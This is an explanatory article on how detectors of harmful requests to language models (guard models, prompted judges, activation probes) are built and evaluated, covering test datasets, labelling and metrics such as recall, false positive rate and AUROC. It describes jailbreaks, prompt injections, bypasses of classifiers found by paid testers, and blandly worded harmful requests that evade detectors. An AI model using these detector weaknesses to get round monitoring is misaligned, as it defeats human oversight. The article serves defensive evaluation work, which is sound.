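# Evaluating detectors of harmful instructions for language models: recall, false positives and prefix-only testing

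## What a harmful-instruction detector does and how it can err

A harmful-instruction detector is a program that reads the traffic between people and a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) and flags requests for help with something dangerous or criminal. Companies also train models to refuse such requests, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, judge that current training does not make refusal robust enough. Detectors therefore run beside the model as a separate layer. OpenAI says it protects its GPT-6 Astra model against cyber abuse with trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection. A classifier is a program that sorts items into classes, and a detector is a classifier whose classes are harmful and benign.

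### The path of a request

According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, detectors run on every request. If a user asks Claude Fable 5.2 a technical question about virology and no detector fires, Fable answers. If the biology detector fires, the system by default passes the question to an Opus model, which is less capable in biology, and notifies the user of the switch. A detector can also fire partway through an answer, which cuts the text off. The system blocks requests that try to extract the model's hidden reasoning and gives no substitute answer.

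OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of models, describes an alarm that pauses the reply while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. The system blocks the reply only if the check confirms that it is.

A detector that checks the request runs before the model replies, so it can prevent the whole exchange. But it can use only the request, and some requests turn out to be harmful only as the model answers.

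A detector that monitors the reply must keep up with the model as it writes. Language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing each from the text so far. A developer must decide how often to run the detector, and *SentGuard* (2026) describes the trade-off. Checking at every token gives the shortest delay but requires one run of the detector per token, and many of those runs fall on unfinished phrases. Checking the finished reply provides the full context but comes too late to interrupt anything. *SentGuard* checks at the end of each sentence. On any schedule, a live detector has only the prefix, which is the text that has arrived so far, so a fair test must also give it only the prefix.

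In the third position, the detector reads the conversation as a whole. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers++* why Anthropic adopted this approach. Its earlier system had one detector for the request and another that read only the reply, but some replies look harmless unless they are read alongside the request. The new detector scores the request, then rescores it together with the reply as the reply grows. Paid testers found 13 serious ways past the old system in 695,000 queries and 2 past the new one in 226,000, which is roughly half the rate. Two findings are weak evidence for a rate, and the two systems guarded different Claude models, although the researchers doubt that this mattered much. The new system cost about 50% more to run.

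### Three kinds of detector

Guard models are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe under a written policy. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical one. It takes in the policy, a list of harm categories and the dialogue, and outputs a verdict (safe, controversial or unsafe) and a category. The team trained versions with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on more than 1.19 million labelled samples. A guard model has to process all the text itself, which takes time. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter guard model that answers at once, took 29 milliseconds per check. GuardReasoner, which is the same size but writes out its reasoning before the verdict, took 792 milliseconds. The reasoning improved accuracy. On requests, GuardReasoner scored 81 out of 100 on F1, a measure that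 penalises both misses and false alarms, while Llama Guard 3 scored 69. *RealGuard*'s own model, which keeps its reasoning internal, scored 83 and took 57 milliseconds.

A developer can also skip the training and ask a general language model whether a request is harmful. Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, appended each request to a fixed instruction, sent both to a Gemini model and used its answer as the verdict. With this method, a developer can change the policy by rewriting the instruction. However, a judge about as capable as the model it monitors can double the cost of serving each request. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard falls between a guard model and a prompted judge. OpenAI trained it for safety classification, but whoever runs it supplies the policy. OpenAI acknowledges in the technical report that the model is slow and that detectors trained on tens of thousands of good labelled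 samples can still outperform it. OpenAI also reports that in some launches, this kind of safety reasoning used up to 16% of all computing power.

Activation probes avoid most of that computation because they classify numbers the language model already produces instead of processing the text themselves. These numbers, called activations, are computed by each layer at every token. They contain information the model has computed from the text up to that token, and later tokens cannot change them. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. In the simplest version, a researcher averages the activations for a set of harmful requests, does the same for benign ones, and subtracts one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the space of activations, and a new request's score is how far its activations lie along that direction. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful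 Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted such directions on 12 models with only 100 harmful and 100 benign examples each.

The watched model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate that a probe uses about 0.1% of the watched model's computation, while separate detectors of four sizes use 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25%. They call the probe figure illustrative because the true one depends on confidential details of the model. Their best probes detected requests for biological weapons instructions about as well as the 2% detector.

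Probes have their own weakness because each is fitted to one model and may work poorly on another version of it. Llorente-Saguer took a direction fitted on the base version of Google's Gemma-3 and applied it to the version trained to follow instructions. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 17.5% of harmful requests, while a direction fitted on the instruction-trained version caught 75.1%. In three other model families, the same transfer lowered the share caught by at most about seven percentage points, so a developer cannot know in advance whether an old probe will still work after a model update.

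Many deployed systems use two detectors in sequence. The first uses little compute and screens all traffic, and the second uses more compute but checks only what the first flags. A false alarm from the first detector leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so many false alarms are acceptable at that stage. If the first detector is a probe that uses 0.1% as much compute as the watched model, and the second uses as much as the watched model, sending 5% of traffic to the second brings the total to about 5.1% of the watched model's compute. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues put a probe first and a combination of probe and guard model second. Their system used less than a fortieth of the compute of their single conversation-level detector and flagged 0.05% of real traffic.

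### Requests, jailbreaks, injections and replies

Four things go by the name of "harmful content", and a detector good at finding one may be poor at another.

- A *harmful request* asks for help whose delivery would enable or carry out harm. It can be perfectly blunt.
- A *jailbreak* is a request worded to get past a model's safeguards. The definition concerns the wording, and the thing requested may be minor: Anthropic notes that some jailbreaks only make Claude reveal its system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which the company publishes anyway.
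- A *prompt injection* is an instruction hidden in material that the model reads while it works, such as a web page or the output of a tool. Its author is a third party, and the user may be the victim.
- A *harmful reply* is text from the model that delivers harmful information or advice.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls hidden injections "indirect" and also counts "direct" injections, in which users try to override the instructions of the company or developer running the model. Here the term covers only hidden injections.

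The four do not always occur together. When a model refuses a blunt harmful request, the request is harmful but the reply is not, so only a detector on the request should fire. Qwen3Guard's policy likewise applies its jailbreak category only to inputs and labels a reply by the harm in the reply itself. Injections make it less clear whom an alarm concerns. Anthropic's detectors cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block.

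### Expressed intent and real purpose

A detector receives the words of a request and perhaps the surrounding conversation, but not the person's purpose. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) writes the correct label as a function *H* = *h*(*T*, *I*, *C*), where *T* is the text, *I* is the intent behind it, and *C* is the context, meaning the person's role, target and authorisation. A request to analyse a malicious program for an authorised investigation and a request to adapt the same program for an attack use mostly the same words, but the detector should allow the first and flag the second. Because only *T* reliably reaches the detector, Schwarz labels the *expressed* request by the action it asks for and does not test whether the person is actually authorised.

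A criminal's request may be labelled benign if it convincingly resembles legitimate work, and a professional's request may be labelled harmful if it is carelessly worded. A detector that agrees with both labels is counted as making no errors, even though it has misjudged both people.

More text narrows the gap a little. OpenAI tests Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent but the whole conversation can. Other evidence has to come from outside the text. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* mentions "account trust signals" as an input to the company's safeguards for Opus models. It also mentions programmes through which security and life-science professionals can verify their identity to get looser limits. Where such evidence is missing, Anthropic blocks by type of activity. For example, Fable's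 detectors are meant to stop the development of working attack code, even though people who test a client's defences do this routinely.

### The four outcomes and who pays for them

Suppose a tester runs a detector on 100 harmful and 1,000 benign requests. The counts are invented.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **100 harmful requests** | 90 true positives | 10 false negatives (misses) |
| **1,000 benign requests** | 20 false positives (false alarms) | 980 true negatives |

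The detector flags 90% of harmful requests (its recall) and 2% of benign requests (its false positive rate).

The 20 false alarms affect ordinary users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It expected this to frustrate legitimate users but went ahead because misuse could be catastrophic. Passing blocked questions to a weaker model only partly solves the problem, and it helps least the researchers who came for the stronger one. Users can also be charged for wrongly blocked requests, because Anthropic bills some requests that its biology detector stops before any answer appears, to deter coordinated attacks.

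The 10 missed instructions harm the people the attack reaches, who had no part in the conversation, and the developer's reputation, but not the person who sent them.

Developers of a detector must choose how to weigh false positives against missed attacks. In tuning detectors of cyberattack requests, Kramár and colleagues gave a weight of 50 to the false positive rate on ordinary traffic, 5 to the share of attacks missed, and 2 to the false positive rate on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. The large weight on ordinary traffic is reasonable because the weights apply to rates and attacks are rare. An extra percentage point of false positives on ordinary traffic therefore flags far more people than an extra percentage point of misses lets through. The low weight of 2 is more debatable, because it puts most of the remaining false positives on security professionals.

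### Scores and thresholds

Most detectors produce a score before a verdict. A probe outputs a score directly, while a guard model's score can be the probability it assigns to the word "unsafe". The detector flags the input when the score exceeds a threshold that the operator sets.

A detector might give three requests scores between 0 and 1. The first asks for an email that will trick a company's staff into giving up their passwords, and scores 0.9. The second, from someone who runs security training, asks what makes such emails convincing. It is benign and scores 0.6. The third asks for a "routine notice" that gets staff to reply with their passwords. It is as harmful as the first but blandly worded, and scores 0.4.

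With a threshold of 0.7, the detector catches the first request, allows the trainer's and misses the third. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches both harmful requests but also blocks the trainer's. A threshold of 0.5 is worse than 0.7, since it blocks the trainer's request and still misses the third. No threshold classifies all three correctly, because the trainer's benign request scores higher than the harmful third one.

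The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows the same trade-off on real test sets. Its strict mode counts "controversial" verdicts as unsafe and its loose mode counts them as safe, so the two modes act as two thresholds. On requests from the Aegis test set, the largest model's F1 was 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, another test set, loose mode scored higher, with an F1 of 82.8 compared with 68.9 in strict mode. The same model produced all four scores, but the threshold and the labellers' idea of harm changed.

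To reduce both kinds of error, developers have to change the scores themselves, usually by retraining the detector. Anthropic did this for Fable 5's biology detector in August 2026. It rewrote the rules that define permitted content, built new training data from them and retrained the detector. Biology-related switches to the weaker model fell by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic says the new detector still "generally" fires on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gives no recall for either version. Readers therefore cannot tell how much of the drop came from better scores and how much from a more permissive boundary.

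## Building the sets of harmful and benign instructions

A tester needs requests known to be harmful to measure a detector's recall, and requests known to be benign to measure its false positive rate. Researchers build these sets in roughly the same order. They write a policy that defines harm, collect or generate requests, label them, remove duplicates, balance the parts and set some aside for testing. The choices they make at each step affect detectors' scores.

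Most of the well-known public sets date from 2023 and 2024, which is old for this field, but testers still rely on them. *ConsisGuard* (2026) used five sets in its experiments on requests, all from 2024 or earlier.

### Writing the policy

A harm policy states what counts as harmful and usually divides it into categories. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, used GPT-4 to condense the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI into one summary, then wrote requests guided by it. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, compared the policies of five providers and kept six categories that all five forbid, including violence, disinformation and illegal goods. Labels based on such broad agreement are hard to dispute, but the set leaves out areas where the companies' policies differ.

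Policies can differ widely on what counts as harmful. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov et al., 2026) gives the example of a healthcare startup that wants its model to explain general wellness but never to diagnose or prescribe. A detector trained to flag all serious medical questions would raise false alarms under the startup's policy, but would be correct under a stricter one. *Poly-Guard* (2025) addresses this by deriving more than 100,000 examples from real safety policies in eight domains, so that a tester can trace each label to a written rule.

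Researchers can also use categories to find where they have too few examples. But it is hard to tell from the harm category alone what the user wants done. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts each request into one of seven harm domains, such as fraud or privacy, and one of six task types, such as explanation, planning or troubleshooting. A tester can then see whether a detector finds privacy violations only when the user asks for a plan.

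### Collecting harmful requests

AdvBench, from 2023, is one of the oldest sets still in use. A language model generated its 520 requests, and they are repetitive. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of them ask for bomb-making instructions, so how a detector handles this one request can change its recall by almost five percentage points. They also found that MaliciousInstruct, another generated set, includes a question about marijuana edibles that is harmless in the many places where edibles are legal.

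Mazeika and colleagues wrote HarmBench by hand. It contains 510 "behaviours", descriptions of things a model should not do, and 110 of them come with an image. In several passes, the researchers removed or altered candidates that many people would have good reason to request, such as writing an encryption function, which is useful to security developers as well as ransomware writers. They also wanted requests where a model would help more than a search engine, so they gave 100 behaviours a background text that the request refers to. In a small check, one researcher searched Google for 20 random requests from each of several sets. Searching was enough for half of the AdvBench sample and for none of the HarmBench requests with background text. The researchers reserved 410 behaviours for testing and 100 for validation, and they ask developers not to tune on the test behaviours or rewordings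 of them.

StrongREJECT is smaller, with 313 requests. About 70% were written for the set, and the rest come from earlier sets, including AdvBench. It includes a request only if leading models refused it and a person with internet access could give a good answer within an hour. Both filters suit the set's original purpose of measuring whether a jailbreak gets a useful answer out of a model. They are less suited to testing detectors, because the first filter excludes the harmful requests that leading models fail to refuse, which are the ones a separate detector is meant to catch.

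AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT are also limited because they contain no benign requests, so a detector that flags everything gets a perfect F1 on them. The largest model in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* scored 100 on HarmBench's requests in strict mode, and Llama Guard 3 scored 99. These scores show that both detectors find plainly harmful requests, but they don't measure false alarms.

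*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is much larger and was built differently. Its opening questions came from earlier collections of attempts to provoke a model into bad behaviour. A small model, Alpaca-7B, answered them, and more than 70 crowdworkers labelled the resulting question-answer pairs under 14 categories. The advertised size of 333,963 pairs counts repeated labels of the same pair. The set has 99,734 distinct pairs, drawn from 16,851 questions, with about 3.3 labels per pair.

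Each BeaverTails label applies to a question and its answer together. If a user asks how to make an illegal drug and the model steers the user away, annotators can mark the pair as safe even though the question is harmful. Testers can therefore use the dataset to evaluate a detector that reads replies, but applying its labels to the questions alone would mislabel many harmful requests as benign.

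These sets also draw on one another and on common sources. BeaverTails, SafeRLHF and AegisSafetyTest all use questions from conversations that Anthropic published. StrongREJECT contains part of AdvBench, the standard behaviours in HarmBench are modelled on those in AdvBench, and OpenSafeIntent starts from SafeRLHF. High recall on five of these sets is therefore weaker evidence than high recall on five independent sets, and a detector's training data may include the sources of its test items.

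### WildGuardMix, from generation to test split

WildGuardMix has both harmful and benign items and shows every step of the construction. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) built it from about 92,000 labelled items, some with replies and some without.

They began with 13 harm categories and listed narrow topics under each by hand, such as body shaming in the stereotypes category. GPT-4 received a topic with its category and a definition, and wrote three requests at a time. The narrow topics kept it from repeating the same few obvious requests. A program then removed requests that shared too many short word sequences with others. This catches copies and light edits, but it can miss two requests for the same thing in different words.

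For the benign set, GPT-4 wrote harmless questions about sensitive subjects and questions that only look dangerous. One asks for the social security number of Captain Ahab, a character in *Moby-Dick*. The researchers then used a second system to reword both harmful and benign requests in the style of real jailbreaks. Among the generated requests without a reply, 11,289 harmful and 11,411 benign ones have jailbreak wording. If only harmful requests had this wording, a detector could have labeled them by the wording alone. The direct requests are less balanced, with 10,451 harmful and 3,086 benign.

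The balance of safe and harmful examples in the training data also shifts the boundary a detector learns. When the Qwen team doubled the share of safe examples, its model began to pass borderline requests it had previously flagged.

Rao and colleagues added 1,888 requests from logs of real conversations and 9,491 from older human-written sets. For many of the generated requests, they also collected both a compliant reply and a refusal. GPT-4 labelled these items, and the researchers moved those whose label differed from the intended one.

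For the test split, the researchers set aside 1,725 pairs of request and reply. Three annotators judged whether each request was harmful, whether the reply refused, and whether the reply was harmful. They were told to judge the request without regard to the reply. The researchers used the majority label and dropped items on which no two annotators agreed. They then ran GPT-4 on the set and inspected by hand every item where it differed from the human label. The paper's table lists 946 benign and 810 harmful requests, which total 1,756 rather than the 1,725 pairs given in the text.

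The training and test parts of WildGuardMix come from the same process, which gives an advantage to any detector trained on it. When Rao and colleagues left the generated jailbreak-style requests out of training, their detector's F1 on the jailbreak-style part of the test fell from 85.5 to 77.1. When they left out only the 1,888 real requests, about 2% of the training data, its F1 on the real requests in ToxicChat fell from 70.8 to 60.5.

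A stricter split keeps whole datasets out of training. Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, pooled more than 25 public datasets and removed duplicates within and between them. They trained several small classifiers on part of the pool, then tested them on unseen items from the same datasets and on nine other datasets excluded from training. Their best classifier's recall fell from 96% on the unseen items to 91% on the excluded datasets. Its false positive rate, calculated from their reported figures, rose from about 0.4% to 2.9%, so testing only on an ordinary random split would have underestimated false alarms by a factor of about seven.

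### Choosing the benign side

A detector's false positive rate depends heavily on which benign requests it is tested on. Ordinary instructions are the easiest to obtain. Alpaca has 52,002, written by a language model, and Dolly has about 15,000, written by employees of the software company Databricks. These sets are large enough to measure low false positive rates, but few of their instructions touch on dangerous subjects, so even a crude detector can do well on them.

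Real user prompts are closer than generated ones to what a deployed detector reads. They include typing errors, odd formats and half-finished thoughts that generated data tends to lack. ToxicChat's test set contains 2,853 requests that people typed into a public demonstration of the Vicuna model. Human annotators marked 362 of them, or 13%, as harmful. WildChat contains about a million real conversations with ChatGPT. But people who try out a research demonstration may ask for different things than a company's customers do, and users' requests change over the years.

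Hard benign instructions test the detector where false positives are most likely. XSTest and OR-Bench, both from 2024, were made to show when models refuse too much. XSTest puts alarming words into harmless questions, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. Poly-Guard includes benign items that a language model made by removing the harm from harmful ones. These should be harder than XSTest's wordplay because they can stay on the dangerous subject.

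The strictest controls are matched sets, which pair a benign request with a harmful one that asks for nearly the same task, so that topic and difficulty cannot explain a difference in the detector's scores.

| Benign data | What a low false positive rate shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions (Alpaca, Dolly) | The detector rarely interrupts everyday tasks | How it treats people whose work involves dangerous subjects |
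| Real user prompts (ToxicChat, WildChat) | It rarely interrupts the users of that service | How often it would interrupt users elsewhere, or later |
| Hard benign instructions (XSTest, OR-Bench) | It does not fire merely because a request sounds dangerous | What share of all users it would block |
| Matched sets (OpenSafeIntent) | It can tell a benign version of a task from a harmful one, if recall is also high | How common such requests are |

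A high false-positive rate is also a bigger problem on some datasets than on others. A detector that flags 10% of XSTest's harmless questions might still be usable, because such questions are a small part of normal traffic, but one that flags 10% of Alpaca would be useless. This is why Kramár and colleagues counted false alarms on ordinary traffic separately from those on security questions that resemble attacks.

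### One matched set, step by step

OpenSafeIntent contains 115 sets of seven requests. Each set has a benign, a dual-use and a malicious request for the same task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use one. A dual-use request could plausibly come from someone with good or bad intentions. Uppaal and colleagues created the sets to test how models answer, but the labels describe the requests, so the sets can also be used to test detectors.

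Suppose the harm domain is privacy, the task type is planning, and the task is to set up location sharing on a phone. The wording of this example is invented, but it follows the dataset's structure.

- *Benign:* "What steps set up location sharing between my phone and my wife's? We both want it for her night shifts."
- *Dual-use:* "What steps set up location sharing on my wife's phone, so I can see where she is on night shifts?"
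- *Malicious:* "What steps set up location sharing on my wife's phone, so I can see where she is on night shifts without her finding out?"

The technical steps are much the same in all three. The wife has agreed in the first request, it is unclear whether she has agreed in the second, and the husband means to deceive her in the third. A detector that reacts to "location" and "my wife's phone" would flag all three or none.

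The researchers start each set with a harmful request from SafeRLHF. Two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each reduce it to an abstract topic and assign a domain and a task type, and the researchers keep the request only if the models agree. Because some combinations of domain and task type are rare, GPT-5.4 generates extra topics for them. It then restates each topic as a neutral task and writes the three requests with the same level of detail and complexity.

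GPT-5.4 often wrote dual-use requests that were too innocent or too malicious. The researchers therefore added a correction stage, in which Claude classified the intent of every request. If the dual-use request above had ended with "before she notices", Claude would probably have called it malicious, and GPT-5.4 would have rewritten it and left the other two requests alone. The researchers discarded any set that still failed after revision.

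Claude then checks that the three requests remain parallel and sound natural, and a program removes near-duplicates. After GPT-5.4 adds the paraphrases, Claude writes one plausible good use and one plausible misuse of each dual-use request. The researchers drop the set if Claude cannot do this coherently.

Four people then reviewed every set. They judged that all of the benign and malicious requests and 97.8% of the dual-use ones had the intended meaning, and that 92.8% of the sets sounded like something a person would write. The agreement is high, but two of the four people whom the paper credits with annotation are also its co-authors. OpenSafeIntent is also small for measuring false positives. With 115 benign requests, one false alarm adds almost 0.9 percentage points to the false positive rate, so it cannot be used to confirm that a detector meets a target of 0.1%.

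### Who decides the label

Human judgement is the usual standard, but people often disagree about harm. In Rao and colleagues' test set, agreement on whether a request was harmful was 0.55 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 means full agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Because the labels are split almost evenly, this corresponds to two annotators agreeing on roughly 78% of requests. Ji and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed on about 82% of safety labels.

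Suleymanov and colleagues got higher agreement when three annotators labelled replies under one written policy. They report an average kappa of 0.786 over nine groups of replies, each from a different source, usually a jailbreak method. The annotators agreed completely on two groups. The other seven average about 0.72, and the lowest is 0.475. A clear policy probably reduces disagreement but does not remove it.

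Model judges cost much less than human annotators. In an audit of 500 WildGuardMix items, GPT-4's label matched the human majority on 92% of requests and 82% of replies. The Qwen team combined votes from several of its models, and the resulting labels scored above 90 on F1 against a human-labelled sample. At that level, a judge's labels might match the majority about as often as a single careful person's would.

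A judge's mistakes are systematic, and other models may share them. GPT-4 wrote many of WildGuardMix's requests, filtered the training data and then helped to audit the test labels. The researchers inspected only the items where GPT-4 and the annotators disagreed, so any corrections could only bring the test closer to GPT-4's labels. They also tested GPT-4 as a detector on this test, where it scored 87.9 against 88.9 for their own detector. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 approved every set in OpenSafeIntent, so the test would be easy for a detector that simply prompts the same model.

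The easiest way to label instructions is to give each one the label of its source dataset, so that every item in Alpaca counts as benign and every item in AdvBench counts as harmful. Zizzo and colleagues built most of their pool this way. The method works as long as each dataset is entirely benign or entirely harmful.

Labels inherited from an older detector are riskier. Rao and colleagues used OpenAI's moderation tool to label requests taken from real conversations. The tool scored an F1 of only 25.4 on ToxicChat in their own tests, and it caught 17% of malicious prompts in tests by Zizzo and colleagues. Some of the requests it labeled benign are therefore likely to be harmful.

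Even a few mislabelled requests can distort a measured false positive rate. If 10 of 1,000 requests labelled benign are actually harmful, a perfect detector flags those 10 and gets a measured rate of 1%. A worse detector that misses all 10 and flags nothing else gets a rate of zero. Before trusting a very low rate or using it to compare two detectors, a tester should read the requests labelled benign that each detector flagged. There should be few enough to read them all.

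Labels for long conversations need more than a verdict, because annotators must also mark the onset, the point at which harm first appears.

### Requests without a clear label

Dual-use requests cause much of the disagreement. Test-set builders can classify them as either harmful or benign, leave them out, or give them a separate label.

Rao and colleagues mostly forced a label on each item. Three annotators voted, and a two-to-one majority counted the same as a unanimous vote. An item could drop out only because annotators were also allowed to answer "unsure". Forced labels keep difficult cases in the test, but they also mean a detector is marked wrong when it agrees with the minority.

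HarmBench leaves out requests that could have either a harmful or a legitimate purpose. This makes the labels cleaner, but it also makes the test easier, because detectors would have made most of their mistakes on those requests. Recall on HarmBench is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector catches requests that a criminal has disguised as ordinary work.

AegisSafetyTest has a separate "Needs Caution" label. Its makers trained a defensive version of their guard model, which treats those cases as harmful, and a permissive version, which treats them as benign. The Qwen team's "controversial" label has the same purpose, but the team used models rather than people to define it. It split its training data in half and trained a strict and a loose model on each half by changing the mix of safe and unsafe examples. Each pair of models then labelled the half it had not been trained on, and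 the team labelled a request controversial if the two models disagreed.

A third label for dual-use requests seems the best of these choices for testing, provided that the tester reports results for it separately. The share of these requests that a detector flags shows how cautious the detector is, and should not be counted as recall or as a false positive rate. An operator can compare that share with the policy it wants to enforce.

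### What happens when testers pool the sets

Each set has its own policy, so a detector can score badly on a set just because it applies a different policy. WildGuard, Rao and colleagues' guard model, had an F1 score of 89.4 on AegisSafetyTest and 72.1 on OpenAI's moderation set. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* attributes the difference to policy, since WildGuard fits the strict labels of the first set but is too cautious for the second. It also found that labels differ more between sets for requests than for replies, and suggests this is because some policies allow borderline requests that the model may still answer safely, while others block them.

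An average over several sets hides the differences between them and can overstate a detector's performance. Qwen3Guard's largest model has an average F1 of 90.0 on seven English sets of requests if the higher-scoring of its strict and loose modes is used for each set. The best competitor in the comparison, PolyGuard-Qwen, averages 87.0. With one mode throughout, Qwen3Guard averages 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose), slightly below PolyGuard-Qwen. The report discloses how the modes were chosen, and an operator who knows its own policy could make a similar choice, but one with mixed traffic and a single setting could not.

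Average scores also depend on how much weight each set gets. *ConsisGuard* weights its scores by the number of samples. At the sizes that Rao and colleagues list, ToxicChat would make up 41% of such an average over the five request sets, and HarmBench 3%. Zizzo and colleagues limited the influence of large sets by taking at most 2,000 items from the test part of each, since one of their benign sets, UltraChat, has 256,026 conversations. Small sets still have little influence. A fifth of XSTest's 450 prompts went into the test part, so at most 90 of the 11,387 test items came from it. If a detector wrongly flagged every hard benign question among them, the overall false positive rate would rise by less than one percentage point.

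Two papers may name the same test set but use different data from it. Rao and colleagues tested on 2,853 requests from ToxicChat, Suleymanov and colleagues on 270, and Zizzo and colleagues on 204. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 53.8 on ToxicChat in the Qwen team's tests and 30 in tests by Suleymanov and colleagues, who gave it the reply along with the request. Scores from different papers are comparable only if the items, the labels and the text shown to the detector are the same.

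## Calculating recall, false positive rate and precision

Comparing a detector's verdicts with the labels gives four counts: true positives (TP), false negatives (FN), false positives (FP) and true negatives (TN). The standard measures are ratios of these counts.

- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- false positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

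The hypothetical detector from earlier has a recall of 90% and an FPR of 2%. It raised 110 alarms, of which 90 were correct, so its precision is 90/110, or 82%. Its F1 is 180/210, or 0.86.

Recall depends only on the harmful items and FPR only on the benign ones, so doubling the number of benign items changes neither except by chance. Precision and F1 do change, because they depend on both groups.

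### Precision when harm is rare

Let π be the prevalence, the share of all traffic that is harmful. A fraction π × recall of the traffic is harmful and flagged, and a fraction (1 − π) × FPR is benign and flagged. Precision is the harmful part of all that is flagged:

precision = (π × recall) / (π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR)

Suppose a service receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and its detector has a recall of 90%. The detector catches 90 of the harmful requests. The number of false alarms depends on how often it flags the other 999,900.

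| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 90 | about 500 | 15% |
| 0.009% | 90 | about 90 | 50% |

Raising recall would barely improve precision. At a 1% FPR, even a detector that caught all 100 harmful requests would have a precision of only 1%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is also a poor measure, because a detector that never flags a request is correct 99.99% of the time.

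Such low precision is acceptable in the first of two detectors, because the second then has to check only 10,089 alarms, about 1% of the traffic. Low precision is much less acceptable if each alarm blocks a user or goes to a human reviewer.

On a test set that is half harmful, the same detector with a 1% FPR would have a precision of 99%. Published tests are often closer to that mix than to real traffic. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors of compromised or abnormal behaviour in AI agents. These agents are language models that call tools such as email or payment services. In the test sets that also included normal behaviour, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples, and no evaluation varied that share.

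Abbasi and colleagues then applied the precision formula to their own detectors. One, a simple statistical model, had a recall of 77% and an FPR of 19%. If attackers hijacked 2% of sessions, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every true one. If they hijacked 0.1% of sessions, its precision would be 0.4%.

The kind of benign session mattered about as much. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary benign sessions and 39% of hard ones that resembled attacks. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the benign sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard. The formula gives an accurate precision for real traffic only if that traffic contains the same kinds of harmful and benign items as the test.

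### ROC curves and the area under them

Recall and FPR both rise as the threshold falls. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against FPR for every possible threshold.

AUROC is the area under this curve. It equals the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. In the earlier example, the two harmful requests scored 0.9 and 0.4, and the security trainer's benign request scored 0.6. Only the first harmful request outscores the benign one, so one of the two harmful-benign pairs is in the right order and the AUROC is 0.5.

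AUROC is also the average recall over all FPRs from 0 to 100%, and this is its main weakness. FPRs below 1%, where most deployed detectors have to operate, make up only a hundredth of that range. A detector can have low recall there and still have an AUROC near 1.

Detectors with similar AUROCs can differ much more in recall at a low FPR, as Llorente-Saguer found in a study of probes on 12 small language models. The best method of fitting a probe had a mean AUROC of 0.982 and a mean recall of 79.7% at a 1% FPR. The simplest method, the difference between average activations, had a mean AUROC of 0.975 and a mean recall of 70.6%, so it missed about nine more harmful requests in every hundred.

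The same test included ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google with 9 billion parameters. Its AUROC was only a little lower, at 0.939, but its recall at a 1% FPR was 30.4%. Hard benign instructions caused much of this low recall. ShieldGemma caught 80% to 95% of harmful requests, depending on their source, when the threshold was set on ordinary Alpaca instructions, but 15% to 31% when it was set on XSTest's alarming but harmless questions.

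These results do not show that probes beat guard models. At the same FPR, Llama Guard 3 caught 93.2% of harmful requests and WildGuard caught 99.6%, both much higher recall than the probe's. The probe also had an advantage over ShieldGemma, because more than half of the test items came from AdvBench and Alpaca, the two datasets that supplied the probe's training examples.

Recall at a fixed FPR measures what an operator needs to know more directly than AUROC does, but it is noisy. Llorente-Saguer had 750 benign test items, so a 1% FPR allows only seven or eight false alarms, and a few unusual items can change the threshold substantially. For one version of Qwen2.5, the measured recall was 71.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 45.5% to 84.0%. The AUROC interval for the same probe was much narrower, from 0.975 to 0.986. Recall at one FPR also doesn't measure performance at stricter settings,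 and a detector with good recall at 1% may catch almost nothing at 0.05%.

Partial AUROC is the area under the ROC curve over a range of low FPRs, for example up to 10%. It is often divided by the width of that range, which gives the average recall over the range, so a perfect detector scores 1. With a 10% limit, nine tenths of the weight still falls on FPRs above 1%.

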